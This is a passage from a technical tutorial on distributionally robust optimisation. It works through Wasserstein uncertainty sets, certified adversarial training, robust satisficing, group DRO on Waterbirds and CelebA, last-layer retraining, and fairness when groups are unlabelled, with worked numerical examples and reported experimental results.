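which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, a standard form of regularisation. DRO gives the penalty a second meaning. A large weight makes predictions sensitive to the input, and the radius sets the charge for that sensitivity. Suppose an alternative model has weight 1 and a mean loss of 0.55. ERM prefers the model with weight 2, but at radius 0.1 the alternative has the lower worst case, 0.65 against 0.7. The preference changes at radius 0.05.

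With several inputs, the penalty depends on how one measures distance. Euclidean distance gives a penalty on the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If distance is the largest change in any single input, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the LASSO.

With squared loss, a limit on the average distance that data points move can leave the worst-case loss unbounded. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show this with data at zero and the loss $z^2$. Moving a share $\rho/D$ of the data by a distance $D$ brings the average distance to its limit $\rho$ and raises the mean loss by $\rho D$, which grows without bound as $D$ increases. Limiting the average squared distance to $\rho$ instead keeps the worst case finite. In the one-input regression, the root-mean-square error then rises by at most $|w|\sqrt{\rho}$, so weights again carry a finite penalty.

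In some problems the penalty doesn't change which decision is best. Suppose a newsvendor must choose an order quantity $q$ before demand $z$ is known, and each unsold paper costs 1 while each paper short costs 3. Additional demand can raise the cost by at most 3 per paper, whatever the order. The worst case is therefore the mean cost plus $3\rho$ for every $q$, so the same order minimises both. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit this observation to Vishal Gupta. It applies whenever the steepness of the loss doesn't depend on the decision. It would apply to the regression above if the outcomes moved instead of the inputs, because $|y-wx|$ changes by at most one unit per unit of $y$ for every $w$. DRO would then give a higher worst-case loss but select the same model as ERM.

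### Training deep networks on moved examples

The regression formula relies on a convex loss. A deep network's loss has many peaks and valleys as a function of its input, so finding the most damaging move can be intractable. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the difficulty by fixing the price instead of the radius. For a price $\gamma$, they replace each training loss with

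$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big\}.$$

If the penalty for moving a point is $\gamma$ times the squared distance, a large enough $\gamma$ gives this expression a single peak. Suppose that near a training input the loss is $\ell_0+gd+\tfrac12Hd^2$, where $d$ is the size of the move, $g$ the slope and $H$ the curvature. Subtracting the penalty $\gamma d^2$ gives a parabola that opens downwards if $2\gamma>H$, with its peak at $d=g/(2\gamma-H)$. With $H=1$ and $\gamma=1$, an example with slope 0.5 moves by 0.5 and one with slope 0.1 moves by 0.1, so inputs to which the network is more sensitive move further.

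At each training step, the algorithm draws an example and changes its input by gradient steps that increase the loss minus the penalty for the move, taking 15 such steps in the experiments. It then updates the network's parameters with the gradient at the moved example. If the penalty is high enough, these updates approach a stationary point (where the gradient of the robust objective is zero) at the rate known for ordinary training of non-convex models. The argument requires the loss to be smooth in the input, which rules out networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit whose response has a kink. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst move in such networks is NP-hard, and their experiments used smooth units called ELUs. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

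#### What the certificate covers

After training, the same quantities yield a certificate, an upper bound on the loss under shift. With high probability, for every $\rho$,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\text{sampling error}.$$

The left side of the bound concerns the true training distribution $P$, not just the sample. The bound is tightest when the radius equals the average transport cost of the adversary's moves on the training data. A user who fixes the penalty weight therefore learns this radius only after training.

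The guarantee bounds the average loss, so the model can still do badly on individual inputs. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling error may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they left it out when plotting the certificate. In their test on handwritten digits, the penalty for moving data points was high enough to ensure a single peak for only 98% of the training images. At low penalties, which correspond to large shifts, the method becomes a heuristic.

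The choice of cost restricts the certificate further. Sinha and colleagues usually let the inputs move but assign infinite cost to changing a label, so the share of each label in the distribution stays the same at any radius. In the pneumonia example, the share of sick patients changed under covariate, label and concept shift alike, so a certificate with this cost covers none of the three cases. (Sinha and colleagues call this a covariate-shift adversary, but moving a pneumonia patient's scan towards those of healthy patients also changes how likely pneumonia is for a given scan.) Reweighting, by contrast, could reproduce the hospital with the stricter definition of pneumonia.

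#### How it differs from adversarial training

Standard adversarial training also moves inputs to increase the loss, but it caps every move at the same distance. A Wasserstein set caps an average over all inputs, such as the average squared distance. If that average can be at most 0.01, the adversary can move every input by 0.1, or move one input in a hundred by 1 and the rest not at all. The Wasserstein set therefore includes every attack that adversarial training allows at the matching cap, and more. Adversarial training has no comparable convergence guarantee, because the best move within a fixed cap is usually hard to find and the training algorithm may miss it.

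Sinha and colleagues compared their method with three versions of adversarial training on the digits. All the networks, including one trained with ERM, classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attack, every defended network made fewer errors than the ERM network. The network trained with their method made the fewest errors when the alterations were too small to notice, but did worse than the alternatives when the alterations were large. These results concern deliberate changes to single images, so they don't show how the method would handle scans from a new hospital, which may differ from the old ones by far more than a certified radius allows.

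### A radius for sampling error

For Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the danger is that the sample misrepresents the distribution it came from. Their radius is just large enough for the set to contain that distribution with probability $1-\beta$. For $n$ independent examples with $m$ numbers each, and with extreme values sufficiently rare, it is

$$\rho_n=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

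once $n$ is large enough and $m>2$, with constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that depend on the distribution and on $m$. The minimised worst-case loss is then, with the same probability, an upper bound on the chosen model's expected loss on fresh data from the same distribution.

The exponent makes the radius shrink very slowly in high dimensions. With $m$ variables, halving the radius takes $2^m$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for ten. For the 122 attributes in Duchi and Namkoong's crime data, it would take about $5\times10^{36}$ times as much.

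Later work largely removed this obstacle, since a guarantee about a model's loss doesn't need the sample to resemble the true distribution in every respect. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. For linear models, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani showed in 2019 that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is sufficient. The same year, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy required the set to contain only some distribution with the same best parameters as the true one, rather than the true distribution itself, which also leads to a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$. In 2023, Gao gave finite-sample guarantees without the dimension-dependent rate.

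Even in low dimensions, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found their formula too cautious and recommended choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out parts of the training data. They simulated an investor who divides money among ten assets after seeing 30, 300 or 3,000 past returns. The investor's cost combined the average loss with the average of the worst fifth of losses. In every simulation, the cost on new data from the same distribution fell and then rose as the radius grew. It was lowest roughly where the worst-case value had become a reliable upper bound on the true cost, though Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn couldn't explain this theoretically. At very large radii, the investor ignored the data and put a tenth of the money in each asset.

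This is good evidence that DRO can reduce overfitting, but little evidence that it handles distribution shift. A radius chosen for sampling error goes to zero as the sample grows, so with enough data it will be too small to include a hospital at distance 0.3 from the training distribution. Cross-validation on data from one hospital doesn't test for shift either, since the held-out patients come from the same hospital.

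### Worst-case loss and loss on the target

Other guarantees keep the radius fixed and compare the learned model's worst-case loss over the set with the lowest worst-case loss any model could achieve. Duchi and Namkoong's convergence rates for reweighting are one example, and Lee and Raginsky proved similar results for Wasserstein sets in 2018. Even if the target distribution lies in the set, it may be much milder than the worst case, and a different model might do far better on it. Of the two regression models above, DRO at radius 0.1 selects the one with weight 1. If the data never shift, that model's loss is 0.55, while the other's is 0.5.

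Li and colleagues therefore study the loss on the actual target. They compare ERM and DRO with robust satisficing, a method that Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023. The user of robust satisficing specifies an acceptable loss $\tau$ instead of a radius. The method then finds the model for which the excess over $\tau$ grows most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training data:

$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge0} \; k \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\le\tau+k\,W(Q,\hat P)\;\text{ for every } Q.$$

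The smallest possible $k$ is called the fragility. In the regression example, the condition requires a mean training loss of at most $\tau$ and a weight of size at most $k$, so robust satisficing selects the smallest weight that keeps the mean loss at or below $\tau$. With $\tau=0.52$ it selects the model with weight 2, and with $\tau=0.55$ the model with weight 1. DRO adds the penalty to the loss, while robust satisficing minimises the penalty subject to a limit on the loss. Wang, Ran and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for a broad class of convex problems, varying $\rho$ in DRO and $\tau$ in robust satisficing produces the same solutions.

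Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance between the training and target distributions, $L$ the largest Lipschitz constant among the models considered, and $s$ the slack, the amount by which $\tau$ exceeds the lowest achievable training loss. For each method, Li and colleagues bound the target loss by the sum of the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution, the two terms in the table, and a sampling error that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

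| Method | Cost of the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L\,d$ | 0 |
| DRO | $L$ times the distance from the target to the set | Rise in the best training model's loss, from the training distribution to the worst one in the set |
| Robust satisficing | $k\,d$, with $k\le L$ | $s$ |

A larger radius brings the DRO set closer to the target but increases the penalty for robustness. A larger slack lowers $k$ but adds a penalty of $s$. Earlier bounds had neither trade-off and only became worse as the radius or the slack increased.

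These bounds are upper limits, however, so a smaller bound doesn't establish a smaller loss. Suppose the regression may use weights up to 3, so $L=3$, and the target is at distance 0.1. With unlimited data, the ERM bound is $0.5+0.3=0.8$ and the DRO bound at radius 0.1 is $0.5+0.2=0.7$. But ERM selects the model with weight 2, whose loss at that distance was already shown to be at most 0.7. The bounds differ because the ERM bound uses the steepest permitted model, while the DRO bound uses the model with the lowest training loss. More generally, if data is unlimited and only one model has the lowest training loss, ERM satisfies the DRO bound at every radius. DRO does have an advantage in this example, because its chosen model has a worst-case loss of 0.65, but the theorem doesn't capture it.

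A worked example from Li and colleagues shows how much the methods can differ. The training data consist of the single value $z=1$, the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is $|1-xz|$. ERM chooses $x=1$. The worst-case loss at radius $\rho$ is $(1-x)+\rho x$, which is lowest at $x=1$ for every radius below 1, so DRO also chooses $x=1$. Robust satisficing with slack 0.6 chooses $x=0.4$. If the target is instead a single value $a$, the formulas give the following losses.

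| Target value $a$ | ERM, and DRO at radius 0.5 | Robust satisficing, slack 0.6 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Robust satisficing does 0.6 worse when nothing changes and 1.8 better when the value triples. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely each value is, which neither method can determine.

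### Simulations with partial knowledge of the shift

Because $\rho$ is a radius and $\tau$ is a loss, a fair comparison has to derive both from the same information. If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, Li and colleagues set $\rho$ to that size and $\tau$ to the ERM solution's worst loss within that radius. If the direction is known but not the size, they guess the size, set $\rho$ to reach the resulting distribution, and set $\tau$ to the ERM solution's loss on it. Their theory favours DRO when the size is known, and robust satisficing when the direction is known but the guessed size is far too small.

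They tested this on a newsvendor problem with two products, each with a mean demand of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. A leftover unit costs 1, while a missing unit costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. With a plain Wasserstein set, the problem would have reduced to ERM, as described above, so they allowed only normal distributions with a shifted mean and the original spread and correlation. Total orders could not exceed 105, which left little room to increase one order without cutting the other.

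Across 500 random shift directions, with the size of the shift known, DRO had lower costs overall than robust satisficing. Robust satisficing did worse than ERM overall, and its disadvantage grew with the size of the shift. DRO also did worse than ERM in some directions, because it protects against shortages of the second product, which are more expensive, and this is the wrong precaution when demand rises mainly for the first. Its gains over ERM in the favourable directions were larger than its losses in the others.

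In the known-direction test, the true shift was 16 units, and guesses of its size ranged from a third of that to four times as much. When demand rose mainly for the second product, both robust methods could improve on ERM with guesses that were too small, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. With guesses that were too large, DRO did better than robust satisficing, though its costs also rose. When demand rose mainly for the first product, DRO stayed close to ERM at small guesses but became increasingly worse as the guess grew well beyond the true shift. Robust satisficing deteriorated faster, and both methods could still protect the wrong product even though the direction of the shift was known.

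A second simulation involved ten stores that order stock in advance and can later transfer it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand at each store averaged 20 with a standard deviation of about 7. The true shift was an increase in demand with a total length of 4, or about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly, which is small compared with ordinary variation. Both robust methods generally had lower costs than ERM when the guessed shift was too small, and robust satisficing had the lowest costs when the guess was far too small.

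When the guessed shift was too large, the ranking depended on the price of advance orders. At a price of 5 per unit, DRO cost substantially more than ERM and robust satisficing. It ordered so much in advance that emergency orders and transfers almost disappeared, and additional stock brought no further savings. At a price of 20, DRO ordered less in advance and could cost less than robust satisficing, which could cost more than ERM. Since DRO and robust satisficing can produce the same solutions in such problems, these differences largely reflect how each method's rule translates a guessed shift into a setting. At the low price, the DRO rule produced a much more cautious setting from the same guess.

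All these results come from artificial data, and the methods received information that a planner may not have. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that, without any knowledge of the shift, the training data offer no principled way to set $\rho$ and $\tau$ comparably. Data from several places or years can supply some of the missing information, because a user can hold out one place or year from training and choose the radius that works best on it. On real tabular data, however, implementation details have mattered more than the choice of radius.

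## Protecting groups that are labelled in the data

When the training data record which group each example belongs to, the uncertainty set can contain every mixture of those groups, including a population made up entirely of one group, so it needs no radius. Group DRO minimises the worst expected loss over this set. In the hospital example, this favoured the model that did better in intensive care. The user chooses the groups, usually based on a suspected spurious feature, but they can also be hospitals or kinds of prompt given to a language model.

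### Two image datasets with a rare group

Most tests of group DRO use Waterbirds and CelebA. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues pasted 95% of the waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) onto an ocean or lake and the other 5% onto a forest. They reversed the proportions for landbirds (all other birds). The background is the spurious feature. The training images form four groups: about 3,500 landbirds on land, 1,060 waterbirds on water, 180 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that looked only at the background would be right for 95% of these images but wrong for every image in the two smallest groups.

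CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender, which correlates with hair colour in the data, though not by design. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men, so a model loses little on average by treating a male face as evidence of dark hair.

Sagawa and colleagues also used MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. In the smallest of its six groups, the second sentence contains a negation word but follows logically from the first. This group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

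### The objective and the algorithm

With $m$ groups and $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$, group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;x,y)] \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;x,y)],$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them, and the adversary reaches the largest by putting all the weight on that group.

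For CVaR, duality removed the adversary and left an ordinary minimisation. That works less well here, because the dual formula depends on whether a group's mean loss exceeds a threshold, and a few sampled examples give a biased answer. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep both players and update them in turn. Each step of their algorithm has five parts:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for every group.
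2. Draw an example $(x,y)$ from that group.
3. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model with $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$, using the new weight.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta_q$ is 1. One update for each group multiplies the weights by $e^{0.2}=1.22$ and $e^{1.2}=3.32$, which gives 0.61 and 1.66. Dividing by their sum of 2.27 gives 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses stayed the same, another round would give 0.12 and 0.88. In training, the larger weight makes the model improve faster on the second group, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

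An earlier version of the algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ERM for each pass through the data. If the loss is convex, the gap between the averaged model's worst-group loss and the best achievable value shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The bound on this gap grows slightly faster than the number of groups, so doubling that number can require more than four times as many steps. The algorithm uses group labels only in training, and the finished model needs only the photograph.

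### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained language model, BERT, on MultiNLI. They compared standard settings with two ways of preventing the network from fitting every training example. The first multiplied the usual penalty on the squared size of the parameters by 10,000 for Waterbirds and by 1,000 for CelebA. The second stopped training early, after one pass through the data instead of 300 for Waterbirds or 50 for CelebA, and after three passes instead of 20 for MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

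| Dataset | Regularisation | Training, ERM | Training, group DRO | Test, ERM | Test, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
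| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI. With stronger regularisation, its worst-group accuracy was 12 to 79 points higher than ERM's, and its average test accuracy was never more than 2.8 points lower. Regularisation alone made ERM much worse on the rare groups of both image datasets. An ERM model that can't fit every example misclassifies the 56 waterbirds on land first, because they hardly affect the average loss. The stronger penalty didn't help BERT, but early stopping did.

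The standard settings fail because a network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group. The adversary therefore can't raise the loss much by reweighting the groups, and a model that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The remaining errors are on new images, which don't enter the training loss. Wasserstein sets are less prone to this problem because moving a data point can raise its loss even when the model fits the original perfectly.

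#### A small model in which the weights make no difference

A hypothetical linear model shows what happens when training continues until the loss is zero. It scores a photograph by multiplying each of three features by a coefficient and adding the results, and a positive score means "waterbird". The features represent the bird's shape, the background and a quirk of one photograph, such as a twig in the corner. The two training photographs are a waterbird on water, with features $(1,2,0)$, and a waterbird on land with the twig, with features $(1,-2,3)$. The target score for both is 1.

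Suppose gradient descent on the squared error starts with all coefficients at zero. Each step adds a multiple of each photograph's feature vector to them, so the result is always a combination of the two vectors. Only one such combination, $(0.41, 0.30, 0.39)$, gives both photographs a score of 1. A new waterbird on land without the twig then scores $0.41-2\times0.30$, or about −0.18, so the model classifies it as a landbird. Training reaches the same coefficients however the photographs are weighted, although the weights affect how quickly it does so.

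The same argument applies to any linear model with squared loss and linearly independent inputs. Linear independence requires at least as many parameters as examples. Training must start from zero, keep every example's weight above some positive minimum, take small enough steps and continue without regularisation until the loss is zero. Deep networks don't satisfy these conditions exactly, so the evidence for them is mostly experimental. Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton, who found that weighting examples had little effect on neural networks unless they added regularisation. However, the argument doesn't perfectly predict how deep networks behave. With standard settings on Waterbirds, group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM, although both fitted all the training data.

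Adding a penalty equal to the squared length of the coefficient vector stops the small model from fitting both photographs exactly. If the water photograph has weight 0.9 and the land photograph 0.1, as under ERM with nine waterbirds on water for every one on land, the new bird scores −0.26. This is worse than without the penalty, and ERM also did worse with a penalty in the experiment. Swapping the weights raises the score to 0.16, which is on the correct side of zero. Group DRO stops at weights of 0.68 for water and 0.32 for land, where the two training losses are equal, and the new bird still scores −0.13. The twig makes the land photograph easy to fit, so its training loss understates the loss on other waterbirds on land.

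#### Allowing for memorised examples

Real data have the same problem. In the group DRO model trained on Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, and by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\Big\{\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

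Here $n_g$ is the size of the group, and the user tunes $C$. At $C=2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation data, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,500 landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C=4$, the adjustment was too strong, helping the small groups but hurting the large ones. On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

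These scores depend on the validation data as well as the training labels. The Waterbirds validation set divides each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so developers can measure performance on the rare groups fairly reliably when they choose settings. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data, as would happen if a user split a single dataset.

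Group DRO can still help when the groups are somewhat wrong. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related label, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as whether the person was smiling. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

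### Group DRO as ERM on a rebalanced mixture

Group DRO ends up weighting the groups in some proportion, so training with ERM on that proportion might give the same solution. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, proved a limited version of this. Every local minimum of the group DRO problem is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups. If no mixture had a zero gradient at the DRO solution, a geometric argument shows that a small step in some direction would lower every group's loss. That step would also lower the largest loss, so the solution could not be a local minimum.

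The DRO solution is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups. If the loss is convex, the solution also minimises that average, but otherwise it may not. Take two groups with losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$ for a single parameter $w$. (Słowik and Bottou add a tiny term that keeps the best $w$ finite.) At $w=0$ both losses are 0.76, and moving either way raises one of them, so this is the DRO solution. It is also a stationary point of the average loss on the equal mixture, but a local maximum. At $w=1$ the losses are 0.96 and 0, an average of 0.48, so ERM on the mixture would lower the average by raising one group's loss. Słowik and Bottou suspect that this problem is uncommon in very large networks, whose loss rarely curves downwards much during training, but they say that more evidence is needed to confirm this.

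The theorem doesn't make DRO unnecessary even in the convex case, because the right proportions depend on the solution. They also depend on how the user compares losses between groups. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.60 in one group and 0.10 in another. Group DRO selects a model with losses of 0.60 and 0.50 over one with losses of 0.62 and 0.10, although the second model is far better for one group and only slightly worse for the other. Słowik and Bottou propose subtracting a calibration constant from each group's loss, such as the lowest loss achievable on that group alone. With that constant, the larger of the two remaining losses is 0.40 for the first model and 0.02 for the second, so DRO selects the second. Finding these constants can mean training a separate model for every group.

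Protecting a minority group can also make a model much less accurate on the majority when the model is too simple to serve both. In Słowik and Bottou's illustration with a linear classifier, ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly.

### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

A simpler approach is to fix the proportions in advance, usually by giving each group an equal share. One can sample every group with equal probability, which repeats rare examples many times, or discard examples from the larger groups until they match the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues tested equal sampling with the same choice of penalties and stopping times as the other methods. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The group DRO results include the allowance for small groups where it helped.

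| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling achieved most of the improvement on the image datasets, but it did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little. Group DRO can avoid this because it adjusts the groups' weights according to their losses.

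Balanced subsampling, which discards examples until all groups are the same size, would leave 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Unlike reweighting, it changes the result even for a linear model that fits all its training data, because the model no longer has to fit the discarded examples. According to Słowik and Bottou, Lopez-Paz found in 2021 that simple rebalancing of this general kind can improve an overparameterised network's performance on its worst group as much as regularised group DRO does.

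#### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which uses the whole dataset and still benefits from balance. DFR starts from a network trained with ERM and assumes that the network has learned to detect both the bird and the background, and that only its last layer relies too heavily on the background. It freezes everything before that layer and retrains the layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. This requires group labels only for the small set, whereas group DRO requires them for all the training data. The small set should preferably contain images that the network wasn't trained on.

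*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) uses plenty of data to compare group DRO with a version of DFR that draws its balanced set from the training data. On Waterbirds, the two methods had similar worst-group accuracy (90.6% for group DRO and 90.2% for DFR), but DFR had higher average accuracy (97.0% against 92.7%). On CelebA, group DRO had clearly better worst-group accuracy, at 89.3% against 80.7%.

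Delzer and Bender (2026) studied much smaller datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used five image datasets, including two tasks from CelebA and two medical datasets, but not Waterbirds. Except for one medical dataset, they made two versions of each, with 800 training images and only eight in each rare group. They trained an ERM model on each version and then applied the methods to that model. The table gives the mean over all nine versions, in per cent.

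| | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four group accuracies | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR in seven of the nine cases, and a higher average over groups in five. It was also slower. DFR usually needed a few passes through its balanced set, while group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the training data and sometimes more than a thousand. No run took longer than two hours on these small datasets.

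The comparison puts DFR at a disadvantage. To give all methods the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images from the original training set, usually only 32 of them. In most cases the ERM model already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. Group DRO has the same problem without regularisation. On the medical dataset that they left at its original size, DFR had 93 images per group, and the ERM model classified only 81.6% of them correctly. DFR beat group DRO on both measures there, with a worst-group accuracy of 70.8% against 66.7%.

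The validation sets were also too small for a reliable ranking. With two validation images in a rare group, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%. In one version of a CelebA smile-detection task, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with automatically inferred labels, even though four-fifths of the images that the inferred labels placed in one rare group didn't belong there.

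Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a more elaborate method, had the best average over groups in six of the nine cases. It alters images so that the model's decision changes, and a teacher checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with the original label. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a model trained on balanced data, so this method benefited from information that the others lacked.

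### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO assumes that a group will look the same in use as in training. This is a strong assumption about a group represented by 56 photographs. Jo and colleagues relax it with a hierarchical uncertainty set, which lets both the proportions and the groups themselves change:

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_g q_gQ_g:\; W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\ \text{ for every } g\Big\}.$$

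The distance $W_\infty$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits the largest move instead of the average one, much as adversarial training does. Smaller groups get a larger radius, so the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,500 landbirds on land. An f-divergence could only reweight the few images already in the group.

The algorithm measures distance between the features that enter the network's last layer, not between pixels, and keeps the class label fixed. At each training step, it draws an example as group DRO does, moves the example's features one gradient step in the direction that increases the loss, and brings them back within the radius if they land outside it. It then uses the loss at the moved features to update the group weights and the model. Some of these features may not correspond to any real image, so the algorithm minimises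 an upper bound on the worst case and can be more conservative than necessary.

Jo and colleagues tested this by changing the makeup of the rarest group between training and test. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. On CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in the test. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

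| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| Hierarchical set | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

On CelebA, the change in glasses lowered group DRO's result by almost 30 points and the hierarchical set's by 18. Restricting the rare group also leaves fewer examples of it for training, which may explain part of each drop. A third test used coloured digits that were upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in the test. Group DRO reached 65.9% and the hierarchical set 71.8%.

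On Waterbirds, both group DRO and the hierarchical method appeared to improve when the rare group shifted. Jo and colleagues attribute this to an error in the dataset, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels and no shift, group DRO scores 94.1% and the hierarchical method 95.1%, both higher than under the shift, as expected. Correcting the labels raises group DRO's score by 3.5 points, while the three methods in the table differ by only 0.6 points on the original dataset, so a difference that small is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

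## Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but often nobody has recorded one. Speech recognition services rarely ask users about their accent. Annotators labelling a collection of online comments would have to mark every demographic identity each comment mentions. Sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups a model will perform poorly on.

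Without group labels, the main sign of a neglected group is high loss, which can also have other causes. The shadow rule at the home hospital misses 40 patients who were diagnosed with pneumonia but have no shadow. They may belong to a neglected group, such as frail patients whose pneumonia looks different on an X-ray. They may also be cases that no model could recognise from the image, or healthy patients who were misdiagnosed. Giving these examples more weight would help a neglected group, do little for unrecognisable cases, and make the model worse if the diagnoses are wrong.

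### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that retrain on their own users' data. If a group gets poor predictions, some of its members leave. The next training set then contains fewer of them, and the next model may serve the remaining members even worse. For group $k$ in round $t$, the expected number of users follows

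$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big)+b_k,$$

where $R_k^{(t)}$ is the group's average loss, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

In one example, the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, but the service must give everyone the same number. The loss is the squared error, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of users stays each round. With equal groups, ERM answers 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% stay. If each group gains 1,000 new users per round, both settle at 1,582 users. This balance is unstable. If one group has 20 more users, ERM's answer moves slightly towards that group's, and the gap grows to 22 in the next round. It keeps growing until the service's answer is almost exactly right for the larger group.

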